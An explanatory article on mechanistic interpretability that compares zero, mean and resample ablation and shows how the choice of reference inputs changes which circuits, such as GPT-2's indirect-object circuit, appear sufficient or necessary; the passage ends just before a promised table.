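# How the choice of reference inputs shapes mean and resample ablation results

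## Ablation, circuits and where replacement values come from

Ablation means disabling one part of a trained neural network and observing how the output changes. If the network loses an ability, the part probably contributed to it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which algorithms trained networks run, use ablation to find the parts that contribute to a behaviour and to test proposed explanations of it.

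An experimenter can't simply remove a part of the network, because later parts take its output as their input. The experimenter has to replace that output with another vector of numbers. Most experimenters take this vector from runs of the same network on other inputs, but they disagree about whether those inputs should be ordinary text, prompts that resemble the task, or near-copies of the prompt under study.

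### Transformers as sums

A transformer, the design behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream, which Li and Subramani (2026) describe as a shared communication channel in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and each component then reads it and adds its output back. The components are attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks that process each position separately. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score per token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more probable as the next token. A component's activation is the vector it outputs on a given input.

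Because the residual stream is a running sum, the output of a head in layer 2 reaches layer 11 as directly as it reaches layer 3. Researchers therefore draw the model as a graph whose nodes are components, with an edge between two nodes whenever the output of the earlier one can enter the input of the later one. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The size of the graph depends on what counts as a node. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models that Li and Subramani studied, has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, but when they treated single MLP neurons as nodes, the graphs of their models had between 229,376 and 350,208 nodes.

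### The indirect object task

The most studied circuit in a language model performs indirect object identification (IOI). In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". John is the subject and appears twice, while Mary is the indirect object and appears once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and traced how GPT-2 Small completes them. GPT-2 Small is a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

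Their circuit contains 26 of those 144 heads. It finds the names, drops the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction Heads, which depend on Previous Token Heads, produce the same signal in another way. S-Inhibition Heads carry the signal to the last position, where it reduces the Name Mover Heads' attention to "John". The Name Mover Heads then attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name into the output.

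The circuit also includes Backup Name Mover Heads, which do little in a normal run but start copying the name when an experimenter disables the regular Name Movers. Negative Name Mover Heads reduce the model's tendency to predict whichever name they attend to, and so lower its confidence in the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these negative heads, head 7 of layer 10, on OpenWebText, an open replica of GPT-2's training text, and found that its main role there is to suppress tokens that earlier components were about to copy from the context. So a head in the IOI circuit also has a function on text unrelated to IOI, and its average output over such text will reflect that function.

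### What goes in the gap

Write $M(x)$ for the model's output on an input $x$. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe an ablation with notation from causal inference:

$$M(x \mid do(a = a'))$$

The model runs on $x$ as usual until it reaches the activation $a$. There the experimenter overwrites $a$ with $a'$, and everything downstream computes from the new value. Testing a circuit means doing this to many activations in one run. The common kinds of ablation differ in how they obtain $a'$:

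- Zero ablation sets $a' = 0$ and needs no reference inputs.
- Mean ablation sets $a' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a(r_i)$, the average of the same activation over inputs $r_1, \dots, r_n$ from a reference distribution.
- Resample ablation sets $a' = a(r)$, the activation on a single input $r$ from the reference distribution. That input is the donor.

Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and switched to means. They point out that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may have come to rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, which zeroing the head also removes. The terminology is inconsistent, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists resample ablation, activation patching, interchange intervention and causal tracing as names for much the same technique.

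The formulas for the mean and the resample leave the reference distribution open, and researchers have filled it in three main ways.

A general-text mean averages over unselected text, usually the kind the model trained on. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, for example, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) freeze each deleted node at its mean over the pretraining distribution, which for their models is Python code.

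A task-matched mean averages over prompts with the same format as the task prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes the ideal reference distribution as one that matches the prompt in token position and template. Wang and colleagues built such a distribution for IOI, called the ABC prompts, by filling their templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". They averaged within each template so that a given position always held the same part of speech. They decided against averaging over the IOI prompts themselves because every IOI prompt repeats a name, so the average would still have contained the information that a name was repeated.

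In a counterfactual pair, each prompt has one fixed donor that differs from it only in the detail under study. For IOI, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) builds the donor by replacing the second mention of the subject with the indirect object. The donor for the running example is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose correct answer is "John".

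The table shows roughly what each method would substitute for a single activation, the output of a Name Mover Head at the final word "to". The entries are inferred from what the head is known to do, not measured.

| Replacement | Reference input | What stands at "to" in place of the head's output |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | none | A vector that raises "Mary" |
| Zero | none | Nothing |
| General-text mean | Any passages of web text or code | The head's average output over all sorts of text: no particular name, and little to indicate that a name is due |
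| Task-matched mean | Many ABC prompts from the same template | A blend of many names: a name is due, but no particular one |
| Resample from ABC prompts | "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to" | A vector that raises one or more of the donor's names |
| Counterfactual pair | "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | A vector that raises "John" |

Some direct evidence supports the last row. On 500 clean prompts, Zhang and Nanda found that the Name Movers gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.58, and on the partner prompts the pattern held with the two names' roles exchanged. The partner's value therefore adds support for the wrong answer as well as removing support for "Mary". If the clean activation is +1 and the partner's is −1, a blend of unrelated names would probably fall somewhere in between.

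### Scoring an ablated model

Measuring how much an ablation reduces performance requires a metric for how well the model does the task. The usual choice for IOI, and the one Zhang and Nanda recommend in general, is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer, here "Mary" minus "John". It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 Small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. A component that raises the logits of all names equally does not directly affect this metric.

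The simplest faithfulness score is the share of this difference that survives when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit. Write $d_M(x)$ for the full model's logit difference on a prompt $x$, and $d_C(x)$ for the logit difference that remains under this ablation. The score is then

$$100 \times \frac{d_C(x)}{d_M(x)}$$

A score of 100% means that the circuit alone separates the two names as well as the whole model does. Scores can exceed 100%, for example when ablation removes components that lower the right answer's score, and they are negative when the circuit scores the wrong name higher. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts before dividing. Their circuit had an average logit difference of 3.10, compared with 3.56 for the whole model, which gives 87%. A logit difference of 3.10 corresponds to odds of roughly 22 to 1 in favor of the right name. They obtained this result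 by mean-ablating attention heads, using means from ABC prompts, and left the MLP blocks intact.

Some later work, such as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), subtracts the score of the empty circuit (the model with every node ablated) from both the numerator and the denominator. A circuit then gets no credit for performance that remains when every node is ablated.

Ablating everything outside a circuit tests whether the circuit is enough for the task, while ablating only the circuit tests whether the model needs it. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the regular Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because backup heads took over. This makes the Name Movers look almost dispensable, although they do much of the copying in a normal run. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements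 to an OR gate, where either input is enough and removing one has no visible effect. In an AND gate, removing either input breaks the behaviour, and neither is enough alone.

Careful studies therefore run both experiments. Gao and colleagues froze all but a handful of nodes, and the model kept its performance on their tasks. When they then deleted those nodes from the full model, it lost that performance. Li and Subramani add a control to the deletion experiment. Removing any set of components reduces a model's capacity somewhat, so they compare the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size and mix of component types.

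The results of both tests depend on the replacement values. A circuit that passes the first test has been shown to be sufficient only when it receives the information those values still supply. For example, if the values already carry the information that a name should come next, the circuit doesn't have to compute it.

### One choice among six

Miller and colleagues break the design of a circuit ablation into six choices:

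1. Granularity: whether the units are layers, attention heads and MLP blocks, single neurons or finer features.
2. Component type: whether to overwrite a node's output for everything downstream, a single edge between two nodes, or a whole path from input to output.
3. Replacement value: zero, random noise, a mean or a resampled activation.
4. Token positions: all of them, or only those that the circuit's description leaves out.
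5. Direction: whether to run the clean prompt and damage it, or to run an altered prompt and restore clean activations.
6. Set: whether to intervene on the circuit or on its complement, everything outside it.

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies on these points and found that no two made all the same choices. Some of the choices have a natural answer. For a circuit specified as a set of edges, for example, they would ablate edges. The replacement value has no such default, and its entry in their list covers two decisions, which operation to use (such as mean or resample) and which inputs to apply it to. Two papers can therefore both report mean ablation when one averaged over web text and the other over ABC prompts.

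Two studies that use different reference inputs may be measuring different things. Miller and colleagues write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." On their account, researchers should use zero ablation if they want the IOI circuit to include the machinery that decides a name should come next. If they take that much as given and ask only how the model picks the right name, they should use mean ablation. Miller and colleagues therefore reject the view that there is a single fact about which heads perform IOI, and that when two references disagree, at least one must be a poor way to measure it.

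Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) take much the same position in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They note that if the counterfactual partner swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is a different task from producing the indirect object at all. Their benchmark therefore fixes the partners of every prompt in advance.

The choice could still be harmless, since two tasks that differ on paper might use the same heads to the same degree. Only experiments can show whether they do, and the early results for IOI are not encouraging. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) scored the same 26 heads at 0.956 with ABC means and at 0.644 with single ABC donors, on a scale where the full model gets 1. The scores differed even though both used the ABC prompts as the reference. Researchers have not settled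 on a standard since. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026) measures how much the apparent effect of fixed sets of heads depends on the replacement distribution, without assuming that one circuit will hold up under every kind of intervention.

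## What a reference distribution keeps and what it removes

A replacement value preserves whatever the reference inputs share with the prompt. To make that exact, split the activation into two parts. For a prompt $x$ and a reference distribution whose average activation is $\mu$,

$$a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

where the deviation $\delta(x)$ is whatever remains after subtracting the average. *Thinking Sparks!* uses this split to compare ways of ablating attention heads. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation writes $\mu$ into the gap and so removes only $\delta(x)$. Resample ablation writes $\mu + \delta(r)$, which also removes the prompt's deviation but puts the donor's deviation in its place.

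Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Name Mover Head writes 4 units of "a name comes next" and 3 units of "Mary" at the final "to". On every ABC prompt it also writes 4 units of "a name comes next", plus 3 units of whichever name it copies. If the ABC prompts use a hundred names equally often, the head's average output is still 4 units of "a name comes next", but only 0.03 units of each name. Mean ablation therefore removes almost all the support for "Mary" but keeps the 4 units of "a name comes next", while zero ablation removes both.

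Wang and colleagues give the general rule that mean ablation removes information that varies across the reference distribution and preserves information that is constant. Mean ablation can also remove information that the references never contained. No ABC prompt repeats a name, so the ABC average lacks the signal that a name was repeated. That signal is therefore part of $\delta(x)$, which the ablation removes.

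The table applies the split to four kinds of information an activation might carry on an IOI prompt. The entries follow from the reasoning above and are not measurements.

| Information | Zero | General-text mean | ABC mean | IOI mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The component's usual offset on any text | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| A name comes next | Lost | Mostly lost | Kept | Kept |
| One of the names was repeated | Lost | Mostly lost | Lost | Kept |
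| The answer is "Mary" | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

What an average keeps also depends on how the experimenter groups the references. The ABC and IOI columns assume a separate average for each template and token position. An average pooled over all positions would mix activations at the final "to" with those at verbs and commas, and would lose most of the information that a name comes next.

The metric can hide some of these differences. A signal that favours all names equally largely cancels out of the logit difference, but it affects the probability of "Mary", because "Mary" also competes with words like "the". Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.3% of prompts but gave it an average probability of only 49%. A circuit that had lost the signal that a name comes next could in principle keep a good logit difference while its probability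 for "Mary" fell sharply.

### The argument that the ablation defines the task

The split makes it possible to lay out, in four steps, why Miller and colleagues hold that a task can't be separated from the ablation:

1. A circuit for a task is a set of components or edges that can perform the task when the experimenter ablates everything else.
2. The ablated parts still pass their replacement values to the circuit, and the circuit can use any information in those values.
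3. The circuit therefore has to include the machinery for producing a piece of information only if the task needs it and the ablation destroys it.
4. The prompts and the metric don't settle which information the ablation destroys. Two experimenters can use the same IOI prompts, and one can supply "a name comes next" for free while the other withholds it.

It follows that the smallest sufficient circuit can differ between two ablations even when the model, prompts and metric are the same.

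The definition in step 1 is the step most open to challenge. One could instead define a circuit as everything the model uses in a normal run, whatever happens under intervention. The IOI circuit would then include the machinery behind "a name comes next" regardless of the experiment. But it would also include much more, such as whatever the model uses to identify text as English. Researchers who want a circuit for something narrower have to decide what to take for granted, and they do this by choosing the reference distribution.

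### Two compiled transformers

Nobody knows the right circuit in a trained model independently of the experiments. Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, avoids this problem because the experimenter can read the program. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used two Tracr models to test automatic circuit-search algorithms. One model reverses a list. The other, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". Given a, x, b, x, it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

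X-Proportion has two layers with one attention head each, but it uses only the MLP block in the first layer and the head in the second. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge from the input to that head as part of the true circuit. Miller and colleagues read the program and found that the model uses only the positional encoding from this edge.

The split predicts that the edge can be left out of the circuit under resample ablation but has to stay in under zero ablation. At position $t$ the edge carries a position vector $p_t$ plus a vector for the character at that position. Suppose the prompt is y, x, z, x, w and the donor is z, w, w, y, x. At position 2 the character changes from "x" to "w", but $p_2$ is the same in both. Resampling the edge therefore changes only the character vector, which the head doesn't use, so the output stays correct. Zero ablation also deletes $p_2$, which the head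 needs to pick out the earlier characters.

Nobody disputes what this edge does. The two ablations disagree only about whether to count working out positions as part of the task.

Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms:

- ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It ablates one edge at a time and permanently removes the edge if the output moves by less than a chosen threshold.
- Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the components, with a reward for masking as many as possible while keeping the output close to the original.
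- HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning) estimates the effect of each ablation from a gradient and keeps the components with the highest scores.

Each algorithm's score is the area under a curve that plots the share of true edges found against the share of false edges included, as the threshold varies. An area of 1 means some threshold recovers exactly the true circuit. The curves are drawn pessimistically between the measured points, so a score below 0.5 isn't necessarily worse than guessing.

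They defined the true circuits as the edges needed under zero ablation, but in their main experiments they searched with resampled activations. Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuits as the edges needed under resampling and ran the searches again. In each cell below, X-Proportion comes first and list reversal second.

| Algorithm | True circuit from zeros, search with resampling (Conmy and colleagues) | True circuit from zeros, search with zeros (Conmy and colleagues) | True circuit from resampling, search with resampling (Miller and colleagues) |
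|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.679, 0.200 | 1.000, 1.000 | Perfect on both |
| Subnetwork Probing | 0.525, 0.193 | 0.829, 0.801 | Perfect on both |
| HISP | 0.679, 0.577 | 0.679, 0.577 | Perfect on both |

ACDC gives the cleanest comparison. It failed when the search and the true circuit came from different ablations and succeeded both times they matched.

The other two rows are harder to interpret because Miller and colleagues also changed what the algorithms score. In the original experiments, Subnetwork Probing and HISP scored nodes, and Conmy and colleagues then included every edge between two sufficiently important nodes, even if the edge itself was unimportant. Miller and colleagues adapted both algorithms to score edges directly. HISP's scores were identical in the first two columns, which suggests that the conversion from nodes to edges, not the ablation, had limited its performance.

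Conmy and colleagues report that they randomised the positional embeddings of their corrupted inputs because otherwise they didn't recover the components that depend only on position. Randomising makes positional information vary across the references, so resampling should destroy it, much as zeroing does. If the scored runs included this change, constant positional information can't fully explain ACDC's low scores. Miller and colleagues' matched result doesn't depend on this.

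For trained language models, the result is reversed. Researchers found the IOI circuit using ABC prompts, not zeros, and ACDC also recovers it better with ABC prompts. Conmy and colleagues report an area of 0.869 with resampling and 0.539 with zeros. The matching account predicts this, although zero ablation could also do worse simply because it disrupts trained models more. Later work tests the account more directly, using trained models with a known circuit.

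The same ambiguity affects circuit size. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on a small model that completes variable names in Python documentation. At the same threshold, it kept 98 edges with resampling and 177 with zeros. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also reports that zero ablation requires more components for good performance. Its explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant components into states they don't normally encounter. So a larger circuit under zero ablation may include more of the task, as in X-Proportion, or parts that only limit the damage from zeroing. We can't tell which from the number of edges. For X-Proportion we can check the program, but we don't have one for a trained model.

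### Does every circuit become correct relative to something?

If the ablation helps to define the task, a researcher whose circuit fails one test could switch to a test it passes and say that this test reflects the task they meant all along. Claims about circuits would then be very hard to refute.

The Tracr results limit this worry. Once the experimenter fixes an ablation, a proposed circuit for X-Proportion is either sufficient or not, and no choice of ablation will make an arbitrary set of edges sufficient. For example, a circuit that cuts the output off from everything that depends on the characters will fail under both zero ablation and resampling from other strings. The choice of ablation can change whether particular edges belong to the circuit, for reasons the experimenter can state.

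A commenter on the forum post by Miller and colleagues argued that a sufficiently precise question settles which ablation to use. A researcher who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, for instance, should use zero ablation. Miller and colleagues replied that this was the point they had been trying to make. On this view, the choice of ablation is no more arbitrary than the choice of question, and a researcher who switches tests after a failure is now asking a different question.

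This answers the objection that any choice is acceptable, but it doesn't fully determine a procedure. For example, the question "Given that a name comes next, how does the model choose the right one?" rules out zero ablation but leaves open whether to average over the ABC prompts or draw one at a time. According to the post, it's often unclear which is better. The choice can matter a lot, as the gap between the two ABC scores for the same IOI heads showed.

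"Use mean ablation" is also an incomplete answer, because it leaves open which inputs to average over. Another commenter pointed out that a mean over web text should work about as well as zero ablation for including the name-predicting machinery, and the reply acknowledged that the post's wording had been imprecise. To ask a clear question, the experimenter has to list the facts that the circuit may take as given, then find inputs that hold exactly those facts constant. Counterfactual pairs can hold much more constant than ABC prompts do, which narrows the task further.

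Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, try to remove the remaining freedom. They propose one question for every component: how well could the model have done on this task without it? They require the replacement to be independent of the prompt, and among all such replacements they choose the constant that does the least damage:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M(x \mid do(a(x) = a)),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

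Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the original one, and the expectation is over the task prompts. Every fixed replacement value, including zero and the mean, does at least as much damage on average as $a^*$. An independently drawn donor does too, because its expected damage is an average over fixed values.

Li and Janson divide the damage from an ablation into deletion, the loss of information about the prompt, and spoofing, the insertion of misleading information. Zero, mean and independent resample ablation all delete the same information, because their replacement values don't depend on the prompt. Any damage beyond that of $a^*$ must come from spoofing. For the median head or MLP block on IOI, the damage under $a^*$ was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resampling and 33.0% of that under a mean over the IOI prompts.

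This appears to contradict the claim that zero ablation removes more than mean ablation does, because the two accounts use "information" differently. "A name comes next" is true of every IOI prompt, so it doesn't distinguish IOI prompts from one another, and in Li and Janson's sense it isn't information about the prompt. But later layers process every kind of text, so they need a signal that a name comes next. When zero ablation removes that signal, Miller and colleagues count the loss as part of the task, while Li and Janson count it as spoofing.

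Optimal ablation gives a unique answer, but it treats everything constant across the task prompts as given. It can't be used to find the mechanism that signals a name should come next, since $a^*$ can supply that signal itself. The result still depends on the choice of reference, because $a^*$ is defined by an expectation over the prompts, so a different set of prompts would give a different $a^*$.

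### The case for zero ablation

Sometimes the experimenter doesn't want to keep any of a component's output. *Thinking Sparks!* studies attention heads that become active when a language model is trained further on mathematical reasoning. To test how necessary a group of heads is for the model's behaviour, it switches them off completely and measures how far the benchmark score falls. This deliberately removes the heads' average output along with the deviation from that average.

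A matched reference is easy to construct for IOI because the sentences come from templates. Solutions to competition problems vary in length and content, so the same token position may fall in the setup of one solution and the final check of another. In a pilot on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, *Thinking Sparks!* used means calculated separately for each position. It mean-ablated five heads from the reasoning circuit and, separately, five from the original model's circuit. Both ablations lowered the score on AMC, a set of high-school competition problems, from about 60 to about 50, so the test did not distinguish between the two groups.

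Zeroing groups of roughly five to ten heads did separate them. The AMC score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the original model's heads. On the 2025 problems from AIME, a harder competition, removing the reasoning heads lowered the score more, from 26.6 to 16.6, compared with 23.3 without the original model's heads.

Zero ablation can separate two groups of heads without measuring the right difference between them. If the groups cause equal damage under mean ablation, which removes only their deviations from the average output, but unequal damage under zero ablation, which also removes the average, then the most likely cause is the average itself. One group may write a larger constant that later layers depend on, which would have little to do with reasoning. A badly matched mean could also have hidden a real difference, and the pilot can't rule that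 out. The same doubt applies to the most dramatic result, in which zeroing a third group, taken from a circuit for trivia questions, reduced the 1.5B model's score to 0 on all four benchmarks. Those heads may be essential to everything the model does, or the model may just be unable to function without their average output.

*Thinking Sparks!* treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal, not as an estimate of what they contribute in a normal run. Li and Subramani also used zero ablation for their main tests of necessity, then repeated the main experiments with means over altered versions of the task prompts.

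*Thinking Sparks!* describes zeroing as turning the heads off, and that description fits best when zero is close to a neutral value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) works out when it is, using the scale on which the clean activation sits at +1 and the counterfactual partner's at −1. If $m$ is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the clean one, zero lands at

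$$\lambda = \frac{2m}{\Delta}$$

Zero is therefore neutral only if the midpoint is zero. Suppose a unit's activation is 6 on the clean prompt and 4 on the partner. The midpoint is 5 and $\Delta$ is −2, so the partner's value is 1 below the midpoint and zero is 5 below it, five times as far towards the wrong answer. Setting this unit to zero would push the model hard towards the wrong answer instead of only withdrawing support for the right one. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, units that specialise in a task rarely rest at zero.

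The effect of the replacement values depends on whether the experimenter removes the circuit or keeps only the circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested both, using components that its own method had identified as responsible for a prediction. When it removed those components, the measured effect was 81% with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampling. When it kept only those components and replaced everything else, the original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampling. Some components outside the circuit normally lower the predicted token's logit, and zeroing them removes that effect, so the logit can end up higher than in the intact model. The higher survival rate with zeros therefore doesn't mean that the circuit was any better.

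## Averaging the donors or drawing one at a time

An experimenter using the ABC prompts can either average a head's activation over them or copy it from a single donor. The copied activation includes that donor's deviation from the average, and the gap between the two ABC scores for the IOI heads suggests that this deviation can matter a lot.

### Averaging before or after the model runs

Write $f(x, y)$ for the ablated model's score on a prompt $x$ when the replacement value is $y$. Mean ablation averages the replacement values first and runs the model once:

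$$f(x, \mathbb{E}[y])$$

An experimenter who draws many donors, runs the model with each and averages the scores estimates something else:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$$

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write that mean ablation inserts an average activation, whereas resampling averages the effects of different activations.

The two quantities are equal if the score depends linearly on $y$, but they can differ otherwise. Suppose half of the donors give $y = -2$, the other half give $y = +2$, and a later unit applies a ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The average donor value is 0, so mean ablation makes the unit output 0. Drawing one donor at a time makes the unit output 0 half of the time and 2 the other half, which averages to 1.

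For a smooth function of a single number, the gap is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)] - f(x, \mathbb{E}[y]) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} f''(\mu)\,\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

where $\mu$ is the average donor value and $f''$ is the curvature of the score as $y$ changes. The methods therefore disagree most when later layers respond along a sharp curve and the donors differ a lot from one another.

In a transformer, only some routes from a component to the output have this nonlinearity. McGrath and colleagues show that the logits are linear in each layer's output if the final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes the logits, keeps the same scale. A head's direct contribution to the logits should therefore be the same on average under both methods. Any disagreement must come from the normalisation, the metric, or the later attention heads and MLP blocks that use the head's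 output. Accuracy and probability can make the methods disagree because, unlike the logit difference, they are nonlinear in the logits.

With only one donor, the experimenter gets a single value of $f(x, y)$, which is a noisy estimate of $\mathbb{E}[f(x, y)]$. To reduce the noise, McGrath and colleagues drew 15 donors for each prompt when they ablated layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla language model. Averaged over donors, the ablated layer's direct effect on the top token fell to about zero, as it should, but results varied widely between individual donors. One donor per prompt may still be enough for an average over thousands of prompts, since the errors largely cancel, but it isn't enough to measure how much a component matters on one particular prompt.

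### The case for single donors

Causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of what a network computes, did much to popularize resample ablation. The experimenter replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation, then checks whether the model still performs well. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out, this involves intervening on every connection in the network, including those inside the proposed circuit. If a component is irrelevant under the explanation, all inputs are equivalent for it, so any input can be its donor.

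The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* (2022) argues that mean and zero ablation are poor tests of such a claim, mainly because an average may be a value the component never produces. If a component's activations lie on a ring, for example, their average is at the empty centre. Later layers were not trained on that value, so they may not handle it sensibly. Some real neurons have a milder version of this problem. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) shows one in the language model RoBERTa whose activations cluster around two values, neither of them zero.

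An unusual value can also change performance in either direction. Suppose a model predicts a number, and its predictions happen to rise when an irrelevant module is set to its mean. Mean ablation will then improve performance if the predictions on the test data were generally too low, and worsen it if they were generally too high. Either way, the module appears to matter when it doesn't. Random donors avoid this because the module only takes values that the rest of the model received in training.

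Averaging also removes variation that the model may use. The appendix illustrates this with a three-module model that normally relies on M1 and M2. Training sometimes switched M2 off, and the model learned to use M3 when that happened. If M2's average output is zero, mean ablation has the same effect as switching M2 off, so M3 takes over, performance barely falls, and M2 seems useless. Replacing M2's output with a donor's value doesn't trigger the switch to M3, so the model keeps using M2, now with the wrong information, and performs much worse.

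These arguments are strongest when the claim being tested is that a component doesn't matter. If it doesn't, any value it naturally takes should be harmless, so a clear drop in performance refutes the claim. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. In the example, it combines the loss of M2's information with the effect of acting on a donor's information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The experiment shows that the model uses M2's output, but not how well the model could perform without it.

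A donor's value can also be natural for one component but inconsistent with the rest of the run. Li and Janson warn that later layers may then receive contradictory information about the input, in a combination that never occurred in training. An experimenter who ablates many components can use the same donor for all of them or a separate donor for each. According to *Causal scrubbing*, both choices are reasonable but test different hypotheses. Separate donors test a more specific claim because they break more of the correlations between components.

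Whether the ablated components share one donor or each get their own affects how strongly they push towards a wrong answer. As an idealised case, suppose 100 heads each write a deviation of size 1 into the residual stream. If they share a donor, the deviations may all support the same wrong name and add up to 100. If each head has an independent donor, the deviations point in unrelated directions, and their sum typically has a size of about 10. Drawing a separate donor for every component therefore has some of the effect of averaging.

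A false explanation can pass even a strict resampling test. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes cases in which the effects of different donors cancel because the structure of the task's inputs hides the difference between the true hypothesis and a false one.

### The case for the average

A single donor pushes the model towards the donor's own answer. Miller and colleagues gave this as their reason for wanting a mean when a commenter asked whether it had any use except as an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. They added that resampling takes no more compute than averaging.

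Their clearest example comes from a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. When mean ablation destroys the model's knowledge of the sport, accuracy falls to 33%, as expected from guessing among three options. When resample ablation does so, accuracy falls to 0%, because the replacement values push the model towards a particular wrong sport.

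This 0% also depends on how the experimenters chose the donors. If the donors had come equally often from all three sports, and the ablated model had always named the donor's sport, it would have been right about a third of the time. The donors must have come disproportionately from the two incorrect sports. With a single donor, the ablated model gives a definite answer, and the reference distribution determines how often that answer is wrong.

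Between one donor and a full average there is a continuous range. An average over $n$ independent donors still contains some of their deviations, and if single donors have a spread of $\sigma$, this remainder has a spread of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Averaging over four donors leaves half of the original spread, and averaging over 100 leaves a tenth. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rose as they averaged over more ABC prompts, and that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the published 87%. They suggest that averages over a few prompts still push the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas averages over many only remove information. A paper that reports mean ablation should therefore state how many prompts went into the mean.

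Larger experiments on general text also find more damage from resampling, but they change the reference inputs as well as the operation. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated randomly chosen neurons inside attention heads. With half of the neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60% to 50% with means, 48% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with resampling. However, the means came from the evaluation dataset, while the donors were random characters, random tokens or text generated by another model. These unusual inputs may cause some of the extra damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value and the reference distribution among the choices that studies often leave implicit. Both changed in this experiment, though that is clear only on a close reading.

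Pochinkov and colleagues also propose a compromise called peak ablation, which fixes each neuron at its most common value. The replacement is then a value the neuron actually takes, but it carries no information specific to one donor. Mistral's accuracy was 51% under peak ablation, slightly better than under mean ablation. Most of the neurons they examined had roughly symmetrical activations centred on zero, which would explain why peaks, means and zeros gave similar results.

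### A scale for replacement values

When prompts come in opposite pairs, we can measure how far a replacement value pushes the model. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu pair true statements with false ones that differ only in the fact asserted. They examine one number at a time, usually the activation of a single neuron.

Let $a(x)$ be this number on the prompt and $a(x')$ its value on the partner. The midpoint and the contrast are

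$$m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A value's dose is its position on the scale already used for zero ablation, which runs from +1 (clean) through 0 (midpoint) to −1 (partner). The value that belongs to a dose $\lambda$ is therefore

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives $m - \Delta/2$, which is $a(x)$, and setting $\lambda = -1$ gives $a(x')$. To find the dose of an arbitrary replacement value $v$, set $a(\lambda) = v$ and solve for $\lambda$:

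$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

This only changes the units, so it holds whatever the network does with the value. $\Delta$ must be nonzero, because there is no difference to measure if a neuron has the same activation on both prompts.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. When the model runs on the true statement, the midpoint is $m = 2$ and the contrast is $\Delta = -2$. If the model runs on the false statement instead, the midpoint stays the same but the contrast becomes +2. The table gives the doses for both runs.

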